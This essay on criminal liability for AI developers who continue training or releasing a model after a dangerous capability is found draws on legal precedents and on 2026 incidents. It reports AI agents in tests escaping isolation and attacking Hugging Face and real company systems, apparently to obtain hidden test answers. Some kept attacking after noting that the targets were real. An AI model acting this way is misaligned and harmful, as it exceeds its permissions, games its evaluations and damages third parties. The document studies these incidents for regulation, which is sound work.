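OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations "with reduced safeguards" so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Scientific American reported that they were trying to get the hidden answers to the test.

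Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents being tested took unauthorized actions online. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

An exception for any work with a safety purpose would have covered this evaluation if there had already been a finding about the model. Yet Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, thought letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". A test can have a safety purpose and still run on a network that isn't secure.

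Outside testers can make the same mistake. 北京商报 described three incidents that Anthropic found in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. An outside partner had misconfigured the network isolation, which let Claude models reach real servers. The incidents included uploading a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

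The exception should therefore depend on how people do the work as well as why. Before starting, the developer should write down the purpose of the test or training, the number of copies it will run, the controls that will contain them and the name of someone who can stop the work. Outside testers should have to meet the same conditions. Any model that results from the work should stay off the market until the authority approves it, which would remove the commercial reason to label ordinary training as safety research. At trial, the exception would protect an executive who produced such a plan unless prosecutors proved that the work fell outside it.

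A company may also need to pause its safety work temporarily. After the July intrusion, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece before letting it resume. Once stricter environments were ready, it prioritized moving safety and alignment work to them, while much other work on Astra remained paused. A statute could likewise require containment first, then allow safety work, and allow ordinary development only after the authority approves it.

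### Eleven days without training

The September escape led to a broader stop, in which OpenAI halted the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident exposed a gap in its network controls.

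The pause covered evaluation, which the proposed exception would normally allow, but 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's public API continued as usual. This was sensible because the fault lay in the research environment, where more testing could have caused another escape. A law that always stopped public access and always allowed testing would have led to the wrong response. Permission for safety work should lapse when a containment assumption in the written plan proves false, and resume only after someone has fixed the problem.

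OpenAI announced in advance that it would restart only after verifying that the gap was closed and having testers attack the system again. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), work resumed on October 1, after 11 days. This shows that a leading developer can stop its most valuable research for more than a week and start again, which weakens the argument that a legal duty to stop would be ruinous. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions. Kahn also noted that the full extent of the September lapses was unclear, since the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

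OpenAI planned to begin a new run with more work on alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, rather than restart the affected run. Under a post-finding offense, whether the new run was lawful would depend on its starting weights. If it started from the stopped model's weights, it would be further training of that model, and the finding should still apply. If it started from random weights, it would produce a new model, and the developer could begin without committing the offense.

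## When the offense is complete

A crime is complete once every element is present. From then on, prosecutors can charge the full offense even if the defendant has a change of mind. In the hypothetical case, the executive reads the positive test on day 43 and training continues until day 60. The legislature has to decide what completes the offense, so neither day is automatically the date of the crime.

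### Four possible dates

The earliest point at which the offense could be complete is the first forbidden act after the person learns of the finding. Because the run is already under way, the executive would complete the offense almost immediately after reading the report on day 43. Under this rule, no one could knowingly continue building a dangerous model without committing a crime. But the rule needs the short allowance for an orderly shutdown suggested earlier, so the completion date would be uncertain until a court decided what "orderly" meant.

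A legislature could set a deadline instead. If the executive had 72 hours to pause training and report the result, the crime would be complete on day 46. Anyone could work out that date in advance, and staff would have time to confirm that the report was genuine and save their work. But the company could publish the weights before the 72 hours ran out. It could also lawfully finish the model if the report arrived late in training. If the report had arrived on day 58, for example, the deadline would have fallen on day 61, a day after training finished.

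Under a third rule, the crime would be complete only when continued training or deployment put people in concrete danger, such as when thieves copied the weights. A developer that trained in a secure facility and had no weights stolen would commit no crime. Prosecutors would have to prove when the danger arose, which could be hard if the developer never noticed the theft. The training in the invented case may never meet this test. Even after the release on day 120, prosecutors might have to find a user who wanted to misuse the model and had the means to do so.

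The last possibility is to make the offense complete only when harm occurs. By then it is much harder to argue that the test was a false alarm, and a judge can match the sentence to the injury. But two executives could behave identically, and only one would become a criminal because a terrorist happened to choose that company's model. Guilt would again depend on luck, which the post-finding offense was supposed to avoid. The offense might also not be complete until an epidemic had started. Even for ordinary consumer products, American safety rules apply earlier. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a firm that learns of an unreasonable risk of serious injury should report it before anyone is hurt.

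The law can set a different point of completion for each kind of conduct. Nobody can undo the publication of weights, so the first act of release after the company knows of the capability should complete the offense. Pausing and reporting take time, so a 72-hour deadline suits them better. A company that finished training within the 72 hours still could not release the model. The 14 days suggested earlier for a second test and a signed conclusion could run while training was paused. Harm could increase the sentence for an offense that was already complete.

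### The man who never registered for the draft

Some crimes, called continuing offenses, go on after they are complete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statute of Limitations for Continuing Offenses* gives possessing contraband and escaping from federal custody as examples. An escape is complete when the prisoner gets out, but it continues while the prisoner stays away. The time limit for prosecution, five years for most federal crimes, normally starts when a crime is complete, but for a continuing offense it starts when the crime ends.

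The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Toussie v. United States* (1970). Robert Toussie turned 18 on June 23, 1959, and had until June 28 to register for military service, but he never did. Prosecutors indicted him in May 1967, almost eight years later. They argued that failing to register was a crime that continued until a man turned 26, which would have let them charge Toussie until he was 31.

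The Court reversed his conviction. Time limits protect people from having to defend themselves after the facts have become obscure, and encourage officials to investigate promptly. Courts should therefore treat a crime as continuing only if the "explicit language" of the statute compels it or the nature of the crime is such that Congress "must assuredly have intended" it. A regulation described registration as a continuing duty, but the Court held that this could not extend a five-year limit to 13 years, since time limits are for the legislature to set.

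Some parts of the specimen statute would meet this test more easily than others. "Continues to train" clearly describes conduct that lasts. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted Toussie's case with a law against foreign sailors who "willfully" remain in the country after their permits expire, and with conspiracy, where each day's acts renew the threat. Further training can also renew the threat by strengthening the capability. But failing to report within 72 hours looks much more like failing to register within five days, so a court might decide that this part of the crime was over on day 46.

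Whether the offense continues makes little difference for the training itself, because the time limit would start on day 60 instead of day 46. For the failure to report, it could determine whether prosecutors can still bring a charge. Suppose the executive hides the test and nobody discovers it for six years, while the public keeps using the model. Prosecutors are a year too late if the failure to report ended on day 46, but if it continued, the time limit hasn't started.

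Civil courts have been more willing to find a continuing violation. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc.* (2019) concerned coffeemakers with carafe handles that broke, sometimes spilling hot coffee on the user. By May 2009 the company had received 60 reports of broken handles and four of burns. It did not tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission until April 2012, when it knew of more than 1,600 failures. The government sued in June 2015. Spectrum argued that the time limit for suing had started when its duty to report first arose.

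The court disagreed. Goldberg Segalla's *Loose Handles Lead to Tighter Controls* quotes the court as saying that the wrong "perdures", or continues, "beyond the initial failure" to report on time. The five years therefore began only in 2012, according to Justia's summary, *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2019). A federal court in Texas had already taken the same view in a case against Michaels Stores, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

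It is hard to predict which line of cases a court would follow for AI. Hiding a test result resembles Spectrum's failure to report the defect in its coffeemakers, because the public remains exposed while the company stays silent. But Spectrum faced a civil penalty, whereas Toussie faced prison, and courts read criminal statutes more cautiously. The legislature should settle this in the statute, as Congress did for people who hide assets in a bankruptcy. That crime is "deemed to be a continuing offense", and the time limit for prosecution starts only after the court grants or refuses to discharge the debts.

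A continuing duty to report also needs an end. Otherwise, an executive could face charges decades after a test, when no witness remembers it. The duty could end when the company reports the finding, or when the authority learns of it in some other way. The consumer-product and nuclear rules described below both excuse people who know that the regulator already has the information.

### Fines by the day

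Suppose the company must also pay $1 million for each day it breaks the duty to pause. Training continued for 14 days after the deadline, from day 46 to day 60, so the company owes $14 million. If the law counted both the first and the last day, it would owe $15 million. If the company's 72 hours started when its evaluator saw the result on day 40, the deadline would be day 43 and the total would be $17 million. A statute has to specify how to count the days and whose knowledge starts the 72 hours.

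The fine stops growing on day 60 only because the model is finished. The failure to report continues, and if it carried the same daily fine, the company would owe another $74 million by the model's release on day 120.

A cap on the total penalty can undermine a daily fine. In Spectrum's case, the law allowed fines of up to $100,000 for each knowing violation and no more than $15.15 million for a related series. Under that cap, an AI company fined $1 million a day would reach the limit on the 16th day and could then train for months without further fines.

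Counting each day of training as a separate crime is more dangerous when the penalty is prison. If each crime carried a maximum sentence of five years, 14 days of training could expose an executive to 70 years. Each person should face one count per training run, and the judge can take the run's length into account.

### People who arrive later

A new executive joins the company on day 50 and reads the report on day 52. If the offense ended on day 46, the executive can let the run finish without committing it. If the offense continues, the executive should have a separate 72 hours, ending on day 55, and be responsible only for the five days of training after that. Likewise, an engineer who helps disguise the run on day 48 can be an accomplice only if the offense is still going on.

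Companies can also inherit a breach. Applica, which sold the coffeemakers, received the first complaints in 2008. Spectrum bought Applica's parent company in June 2010 and merged with Applica in 2014. The trial court in the Western District of Wisconsin explained in *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016) that Spectrum thereby took on legal responsibility for the reports that Applica should have made. The buyer of an AI company should be in the same position, since otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for a finding by selling the business. But the buyer's executives should not be guilty of anything until they know of the finding.

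### The release that nobody carried out

On day 119, the executive orders the release for the next morning, but the engineer responsible refuses. The crime of releasing the model is not complete because the public never gets it, even though the executive has done everything an executive can do to commit the crime.

The law of attempt covers a release that someone starts but doesn't complete. Federal rules on nuclear defects, in the eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), provide criminal penalties for attempted as well as willful violations. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an attempt requires a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose. Signing the release order and sending the weights to the public servers would qualify, but asking the marketing department to draft an announcement probably would not.

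The Code also gives a defense to people who completely and voluntarily abandon an attempt. An executive who cancelled the release overnight could use this defense if the safety staff had persuaded them to cancel, but not if they did so because an investigator had called.

Under the Code, a person can be guilty of an attempt if the conduct would have been a crime had the facts been as the person believed. The serious offense proposed earlier requires proof that the model really had the dangerous capability. But an executive who believed a test that wrongly found the capability, and released the model anyway, might be guilty of *attempting* that offense even though the model was harmless. This result is defensible, because the executive was as callous as someone whose model was dangerous, but it would let prosecutors seek the severe penalty without proving that the capability existed. The statute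 should limit the sentence in such cases to the one for ignoring a finding.

### Stopping late

With a 72-hour deadline, an executive who stops the run on day 45 commits no crime, but one who stops on day 47 does. The second executive cannot use the defense of abandonment, which applies to attempts, not completed crimes. Similarly, Spectrum eventually reported the handles and recalled the coffeemakers, but a court still ordered it to pay $1.9 million for reporting late and selling recalled units, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Spectrum Brands Ordered to Pay Civil Penalty for Failure to Report*.

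Stopping late should reduce the penalty, as it can under China's law on unpaid wages, but not remove it. If stopping late canceled the offense, a company could train until investigators arrived, then stop and keep everything it had gained. A daily fine gives companies a reason to stop even after the deadline, since stopping on day 47 costs $1 million and finishing the run costs $14 million. A court could reduce the sentence of an individual who stopped before learning of an investigation. The reduction should be small for someone who published the weights.

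### When real clocks start

The four reporting laws below show how much it matters when a deadline starts, though none of them makes it a crime to continue training an AI model.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time to investigate | Time to notify the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear defects | Completing the document that first identifies a potential safety problem | Up to 60 days, or longer with an interim report | 2 days after a director or responsible officer learns of the defect; a written report within 30 days |
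| US consumer products | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is hazardous | Normally up to 10 working days if the information is unclear | 24 hours |
| New York AI incidents | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | No separate period | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
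| California AI incidents | Discovering the incident | No separate period | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The nuclear rules allow the most time before notice is due, and the company partly controls when that time starts. Under the eCFR text, "discovery" means completing the paperwork, so an engineer who has seen the fault but not finished the document has not yet discovered it. The company then has up to 60 days to evaluate the fault, and staff have up to five working days after that to tell a director or responsible officer. If evaluators in the invented case had documented the result on day 40, the evaluation could have lasted until day 100, and the first notice might not have been due until about day 109. By then, training would have been over for seven weeks, and employees would have been using the model for 19 days. Although the rules require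 companies to evaluate defects as soon as practicable, an outer limit of 60 days is far too long for a training run.

The consumer-product clock is harder to delay. It can start when the information reaches any employee able to understand its significance, and the Code of Federal Regulations ordinarily allows at most five working days for the news to reach the chief executive. The firm can then investigate unclear information, but CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* reserves this for companies that are "truly uncertain". After 10 working days, the Commission treats the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed, so the firm gains nothing by deliberately investigating poorly. The report on the invented model would be due around day 55. An AI statute should copy most of these rules but count weekends and holidays, because training runs continue through them.

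Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from either a developer's determination that an incident occurred or facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. A developer therefore cannot postpone the deadline just by refusing to make a formal determination. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's provision, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives more time but does not specify when a developer has "discovered" an incident. Both states let developers amend a report later, so they can file before they have all the facts.

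Neither AI reporting deadline, as written, suits an offense of continuing after a dangerous capability is found, because both run from a "critical safety incident". New York's definition mostly requires actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals the weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behavior and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An evaluation that finds a dangerous capability would not start New York's 72-hour deadline.

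### Whether "immediately" is clear enough

The consumer-product statute requires companies to report "immediately", and the 24-hour limit appears only in the regulations. If a statute required developers to stop "immediately" after a dangerous capability is found, and no regulation set a time limit, the deadline might be the next calculation, the next safe point to save the model or the next morning.

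Courts would probably not strike the law down as too vague. Spectrum argued that its reporting duty was too vague, though it objected mainly to the uncertainty over what counted as a "substantial" risk. The Western District of Wisconsin called the argument close to frivolous and told companies unsure of their duty, "when in doubt, report". It also noted that many criminal statutes contain similar words of degree, quoting an old remark that "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly".

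That answer works better for a duty to report than for a duty to stop. A company can file a report and deny in the same document that its product is dangerous, so a needless report does it little harm, but needlessly halting a frontier training run could cost a great deal. Spectrum also faced no prison sentence. In Toussie's case, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that Congress must speak in "clear and definite" language before a court chooses the harsher of two readings of a criminal law. A judge who applied that rule to "immediately" might allow a developer hours or days that the legislature never intended.

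A deadline in hours is better, provided the event that starts it is equally clear. If the statute says "within 72 hours of discovering a dangerous capability", lawyers could argue over whether the company discovered it on day 40, on day 43 or only after a second test. "Within 72 hours of receiving a written report of a positive result" leaves much less to argue about, but a company could then delay the deadline by telling its evaluators not to write anything down. The statute should therefore also start the 72 hours when someone with authority over the run learns of the result in any other way.

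## Capabilities discovered long after training

In the invented case, an outside researcher finds a second listed capability in the model fourteen months after release. This section sets aside the hidden result from day 40 and assumes that the company tested for the second capability before release and got a negative result. Nobody at the company knew of this capability while training or releasing the model, so neither act was a crime under the specimen statute with respect to it. The offense can cover only what people do after the discovery, and what they can still do depends on who has the weights.

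### Why a capability can turn up late

Testers may discover a capability long after training even if the model's weights have not changed. Test results depend partly on elicitation, the way testers draw out an ability, and people find better prompts and tools after release. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that on certain multi-step tasks, elicitation mattered much more than the model version.

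Users can also give a model more computation for each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a simple method that lets the model read and write more text, compress its earlier work to make room, and submit answers repeatedly. The study describes its results as a "conservative lower bound" because more elaborate search methods might achieve more. Extra computation barely improved results on a health benchmark, possibly because working longer doesn't help a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

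Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further or remove its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that in two families of published models, the larger models had more dangerous capability hidden behind their safeguards. Sometimes the model hasn't changed, and a capability is discovered only because the tests have improved.

When testing their models, developers try to allow for later improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that considers the tools "in the current ecosystem" when it prepares its models for testing. But a test before release cannot include a tool built a year later. The review scored the company's account of such improvements at 25% and recommended more detail on reasoning models, which often become more capable with extra computing.

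A statute also has to settle how much an outsider can add to a model before the developer is no longer responsible for the resulting capability. If a researcher only wrote a better prompt, the original model had the capability, but if the researcher spent months training it on private virology data, the result is better described as a new model. Because the law is about danger, a reasonable rule would count a capability if an attacker could bring it out with few resources, using the access that the company provides. Under that rule, the same weights might have a listed capability when published but not when hosted, because users of a hosted model usually cannot retrain it.

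### What Anthropic found in its old test runs

The best-documented late discovery of 2026 concerned models' past actions rather than their capabilities. It came from Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity test runs, mentioned earlier. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April.

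In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually noted in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop the attack for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

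None of this revealed a new capability, because the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic already knew they could do more. The discovery therefore would not have been a finding under the specimen statute. But it shows that a company can store evidence for months without anyone there knowing what it contains.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

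A company should not count as knowing about a capability just because its files contain proof of it. Once the company receives a credible report, however, it should have to search its records for earlier signs of the capability, including any use by customers. Anthropic's experience suggests that one search that finds nothing is not enough to end the inquiry.

### Hosted, stored and published models

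| | The company hosts the model | The company only stores the weights | The company has published the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can still do | Withdraw the model, restrict users, filter answers, remove tools | Delete copies or lock them away | Stop its own downloads, ask other sites to remove copies, warn people |
| What it cannot do | Take back answers it has already given | Undo an earlier theft | Retrieve or change other people's copies |
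| What the law could punish | Continuing to offer the capability | Keeping the weights without the required security | Continuing to distribute the weights, or failing to warn |

A company has the most control over a model when it hosts the model itself. Anthropic restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on July 1, less than three weeks after disabling them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because a host can reverse a mistaken withdrawal, it can reasonably withdraw a model on evidence too weak to justify deleting it.

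But Fable 5 had been public for only three days. After 14 months, other businesses may have built products on the invented company's model, and a sudden shutdown could hurt people who rely on them. The law should allow a narrower measure if it blocks the capability. For instance, the company could disable a particular tool if the researcher needed it, or limit how much computing each customer uses if the researcher needed an enormous amount. The company should have to withdraw the model if those measures fail.

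A company that continues to host the model is clearly acting, because its chips compute every new answer, so an offense can cover hosting without stretching the law on omissions. Storage is harder to classify as an act, because the company may do nothing except keep the files.

### Keeping the weights

Suppose the company had already retired the model and kept only the weights when the researcher used saved outputs and an old copy of the service's logs to show what the model could do. A legislature might want to make keeping the weights a crime. The possession rule mentioned earlier, section 2.01(4) of the *Model Penal Code*, gives people time to get rid of an illegal object they discover. Under the Code's explanatory note, a ban on possession implies a duty to give the object up as soon as one is aware of it.

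The time that section 2.01(4) allows for ending possession runs from awareness of the *object*, so a company that discovers a capability late gets no extra time to delete the files. The commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Voluntary act includes possession*, which adopts nearly the same rule, explains that the "thing possessed" is the physical object and that knowledge of its particular qualities belongs to the mental element. The company knowingly created the weights and has controlled them for well over a year, so its time to give them up has already run out when the report arrives.

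The company's protection therefore has to come from the mental element, which states define differently. The case notes in the Hawaii Revised Statutes describe a 2000 decision that illegal gun possession requires knowingly possessing the object, but only recklessness about whether it is a firearm. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could be convicted for keeping an archived model it suspected was dangerous, even before there was any finding. New Jersey Courts' *Possession* (2018), a standard jury instruction, requires the possessor to know "what it is that he/she possesses". An AI statute should follow New Jersey in requiring knowledge of the quality that makes the object illegal, and should start a new compliance period when the company learns of the finding.

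A more practical objection to a possession offense is that giving up the weights may be the wrong response. Deleting them destroys evidence and removes the copy that researchers need to confirm the capability or test a filter. Handing them to someone else gives thieves another place to steal them from. The crime should instead be keeping the weights outside approved secure storage after a deadline. The encrypted offline copy suggested earlier would then remain legal.

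The offense should also stay limited to covered developers. If the company had published the model, a student might have downloaded it for a class project and later read about the finding in the news. Deleting the file takes seconds, so under section 2.01(4) keeping it would count as an act of possession almost at once. Thousands of people could be in the same position, and prosecuting them would do little to stop a serious attacker who had a copy.

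### The leather spray that nobody recalled

A German case shows how criminal law can require a company to recall a product it has already sold. From late autumn 1980, a manufacturer received reports that people had developed coughs, fever and breathing trouble after using its leather sprays. Many needed hospital treatment, some of them in intensive care. The company changed the ingredients and briefly stopped selling some of the sprays, but the reports continued, and its chemists could not identify the harmful substance.

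At a special meeting on May 12, 1981, the company's chief chemist told the managers that tests had found no sign of toxicity, so there was no reason for a recall. The managers decided to commission outside tests and improve the warnings on the cans, and to consider a recall only if the tests showed a real defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. The company did not begin a recall until September 1983, after federal health officials intervened.

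A court in Mainz convicted four managers over injuries to customers, including 38 after the meeting. In its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld their convictions but acquitted the chief chemist, whom the lower court had convicted of aiding them. Two of the managers received suspended 18-month prison sentences for the later injuries.

Ten of those 38 people had used cans that the company made or sold after the meeting. The BGH treated the managers as having injured them by acting. The other 28 had used cans that were already with distributors or retailers by then but had not yet reached consumers. The managers were guilty of injuring these people by omission, because they should have recalled the cans.

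Continuing to host a model after finding a dangerous capability is like continuing to sell the spray. If the company has published the weights, copies on download sites are like cans in shops, and the company can ask the sites to remove them, while copies on private computers are like cans consumers have at home. The managers' convictions for failing to recall cans did not cover any that consumers already had on May 12, so the case gives little support for a duty to retrieve weights from everyone who has downloaded them.

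Much of the BGH's reasoning applies to a late discovery. The managers objected that they had not been careless when they first sold the sprays, but the court answered that putting a dangerous product on the market can create a duty to prevent harm even if the seller was not at fault at the time. The managers also could not wait to act until chemists had identified the harmful substance. Likewise, an AI company should not be able to delay because nobody can explain why its model has the capability.

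The legal scholar Schünemann had argued that a manufacturer's criminal duty ends when it loses control of the goods. The judges thought the duty depended on whether the company could still influence events, which it could do through a recall. They also thought that a new manager usually takes over the predecessor's duty, while a former manager must do only what an outsider still can. These rules would help in the invented case, where the executives who trained the model may have left by the time the researcher calls.

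The managers also argued that they had no duty to recall the sprays while the Federal Health Office considered other measures sufficient, but the court rejected this. For AI, it would be fairer to treat official silence differently from official permission. A company that hears nothing from the authority should still have to act, while one that disclosed the finding and received permission should have the protection already suggested.

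The comparison is imperfect because the spray injured people who used it as intended, while a model with a weapons capability usually causes harm only if someone misuses it. For that reason, a court might be reluctant to infer a duty from the release alone, so the legislature should write the duty into the statute. The managers also knew that many customers had fallen ill in similar ways, while the AI company may have only one unconfirmed report and no victims.

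Proving causation would also be difficult. Prosecutors had to show that a product recall would have reached shops in time and that shopkeepers would have obeyed it. In an AI case, they could hardly show that an attacker who had downloaded a model would have deleted it on request. An AI offense should therefore punish failure to take specified steps, without requiring proof that those steps would have prevented an injury.

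### What remains after publication

Section 2.01(1) of the *Model Penal Code* allows criminal liability for an omission only if the person was physically capable of the omitted act. Nobody at the company can retrieve weights from strangers' computers, so failing to retrieve them could not support a conviction under that rule. The company can still stop offering downloads, ask other sites to remove their copies and withdraw any software it supplies for running the model. Continuing to distribute the weights after learning of the capability should carry a serious penalty even if thousands of copies already exist, because each new download may give someone the capability for the first time.

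The company can also warn people, but a detailed public warning would tell attackers which model to download and how to use it. The company should first give the details to the public authority and to people who can reduce the danger, and can issue a less detailed public warning later. If the model can find flaws in a particular browser, for example, the browser's maker needs time to fix them. If it can design DNA that evades commercial screening, the companies that make DNA to order need to improve their screening.

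A company that hosts a model may have to shut down a profitable service after a dangerous capability is found, while one that published the weights may only have to remove a download page and send some warnings, even though the danger it created is harder to control. Since the law cannot require a company to recall weights it has already published, it should require more extensive testing before publication, including attempts to retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

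### Capabilities added to the list later

Suppose the legislature reads the researcher's work and adds the second capability to the list after the company has released the model. The legislature cannot make the original training or release a crime, because the US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* criminal laws, which punish people for conduct that was lawful at the time.

A new law may still be able to punish what the company does next. Sig Samuels of Georgia had lawfully bought a large stock of alcohol, most of it before 1907. In 1917, Georgia banned possession of alcohol even at home. A deputy sheriff seized the stock in 1922, and Samuels sued to get it back. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law was not *ex post facto* because its penalty was "for continuing to possess the liquor after the enactment of the law". The Court compared the case to an earlier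 one in which Missouri had required railroads to build water outlets across their land, even where this meant altering existing works.

A law could forbid a company from continuing to train, host or insecurely store an old model after the legislature lists the model's capability as dangerous. If the weights were already published, the law could forbid further distribution but could not punish the original publication.

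Samuels received no compensation. The majority reasoned partly that people who stored alcohol had known for years that a state might restrict it. Justice Butler dissented, calling the law "oppressive and arbitrary" because a private supply for a man's own household did not threaten the public. His objection is weaker for AI, since stolen weights could endanger strangers. But the owner of a frontier model would have far more reason to fight over compensation than Samuels, whose alcohol was worth about $400.

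AI developers also have a better argument about notice. Samuels knew that he owned alcohol, but a company may not know that its old model has a newly listed capability. A delay before the new listing takes effect would give the company time to test the model. In *Barbour v. Georgia* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction under a Georgia law that the state approved in November 1915 and that took effect in May 1916. Barbour still had more than a gallon of wine in June, and he said he had acquired it before May. Butler later explained that the Court had assumed Barbour bought the wine after the law was approved but before it took effect, when he already had notice of the coming ban.

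A legislature could publish each addition to the list of dangerous capabilities six months before it takes effect. Companies would have that time to test each model they still host or stop hosting it. A positive result already on file should count as a finding from the effective date, but only if someone responsible knows of it, so that no one becomes a criminal because of a forgotten result.

### Investigating reports from outsiders

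The specimen statute counts any "positive capability evaluation" as a finding without specifying who must carry it out. Read literally, this could include an anonymous post with a few screenshots. The earlier proposal was better because it gives the company 14 days after an adverse outside report to retest and sign a conclusion. A report should start that period only if it contains enough for the company to repeat the test, including the prompts, tools and settings. The company should provide a secure way to send the report, because the evidence in it may be dangerous.

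Under the numbers assumed earlier, the company's negative result before release and the researcher's positive result together give a 16% chance that the model has the capability. But if the researcher used a method that did not exist before release, the earlier negative result may be almost no evidence against the capability, and the chance rises to as much as 47%. Either probability is high enough to justify an investigation, but not to justify imprisoning someone for leaving the model online in the meantime.

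A failed attempt to reproduce the result should not automatically end the investigation, because the company may have used a different version of the model or too little computing power. The company should tell the researcher what it tried and give them one chance to correct the test. If it still cannot reproduce the result, it should be able to close the case until someone provides new evidence. Otherwise, it could spend years answering the same mistaken claim.

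The leather-spray case does not settle whether failing to investigate should itself be a crime. The Mainz court relied on a manufacturer's civil duty to monitor its products after sale. The BGH saw some merit in that approach but did not decide whether civil and criminal duties were the same, because the managers had a duty on other grounds. For AI, a fine is enough of a penalty for ignoring a credible report of a dangerous capability.

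The duty to investigate should last as long as the company hosts the model or keeps its weights. The company should also retest a hosted model whenever it adds a powerful tool, such as a code interpreter, because the tool changes what users can do with the model. Published weights may keep circulating after the company has closed, so an unlimited duty would be unrealistic. A limit of five years after the company last distributed the weights seems reasonable. After that, the company should only have to pass credible reports to the authority, which can still warn the people who need to prepare.

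## The incentive to avoid looking, and rules against it

A law that depends on what people know gives them a reason to find out less. The company in the invented case risks prosecution because it ran a test on day 40. If it had canceled the test, it could have finished, used and released the model without committing the offense, because there would have been no finding.

### What a test costs the company

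Suppose going ahead with a new model is worth 100 to its developer, in any currency, and there is a 10% chance the model has a listed dangerous capability. A test costs 2 and is always right. If the result is positive, the developer must abandon the model and earns nothing from it.

Without a test, the company earns 100. With one, it always pays 2 and keeps the 100 only nine times in ten:

$$0.9 \times 100 - 2 = 88$$

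Testing therefore costs the company 12, of which only 2 is the price of the test. Longer prison sentences for continuing after a finding would not change whether the company tests, because it already stops if the result is positive, and if it never tests, there is no finding to make continuing an offense.

The company will test only if not testing costs it more than 12 on average. One way to ensure this is to make it pay for any harm the model causes, and since the danger is real one time in ten, that bill would have to exceed 120. Another way is to fine companies that skip the test. If officials catch 30% of them, the fine has to exceed 40. If officials can fine a company only when its untested model turns out to be dangerous, the company pays 3% of the time and the fine has to exceed 400.

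| Rule | Expected earnings with a test | Expected earnings without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-finding offense only | 88 | 100 |
| The company also pays for harm of 150 | 88 | 85 |
| The harm is 150, but the company can pay only 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Fine of 50 for not testing, 30% chance of detection | 88 | 85 |
| The same fine, but only if the model is dangerous | 88 | 98.5 |
| Offense only, but a positive result still allows a restricted release worth 70 | 95 | 100 |

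Liability gives AI developers a weaker incentive to test for dangers because an engineered epidemic could cost more than any developer owns. A start-up whose only asset is the model has little to lose from a huge damages award, and insurance would weaken the incentive further unless the insurer required tests.

The model also assumes that the test is never wrong. With the error rates assumed earlier, 17% of tests come back positive, and testing costs the company 19 instead of 12. If the law forced a stop only after a second, independent positive, the cost would fall to about 10. Allowing a retest therefore weakens the incentive not to test, but requiring two positives misses more dangerous AI models than requiring one.

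The model leaves out some reasons real companies have to test. A developer that sells a coding assistant has to measure how well the assistant codes, and those measurements reveal a good deal about its hacking ability. Companies also need test results to build safeguards, reassure customers and keep staff who care about safety. These reasons are weaker for abilities that few customers pay for, such as planning the release of a pathogen.

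Leading developers' current testing is weak evidence of how they would behave under a criminal statute. They test for dangerous capabilities even though their own policies impose burdens on them after a positive result, but they wrote those policies, can revise them, and face no prison sentence for misjudging a result.

### Shavell's answer for accidents

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) asked how legal responsibility for accidents affects people's willingness to learn about the dangers they create. Strict liability gives them the right incentive, because they pay for the harm whether or not they knew about the risk.

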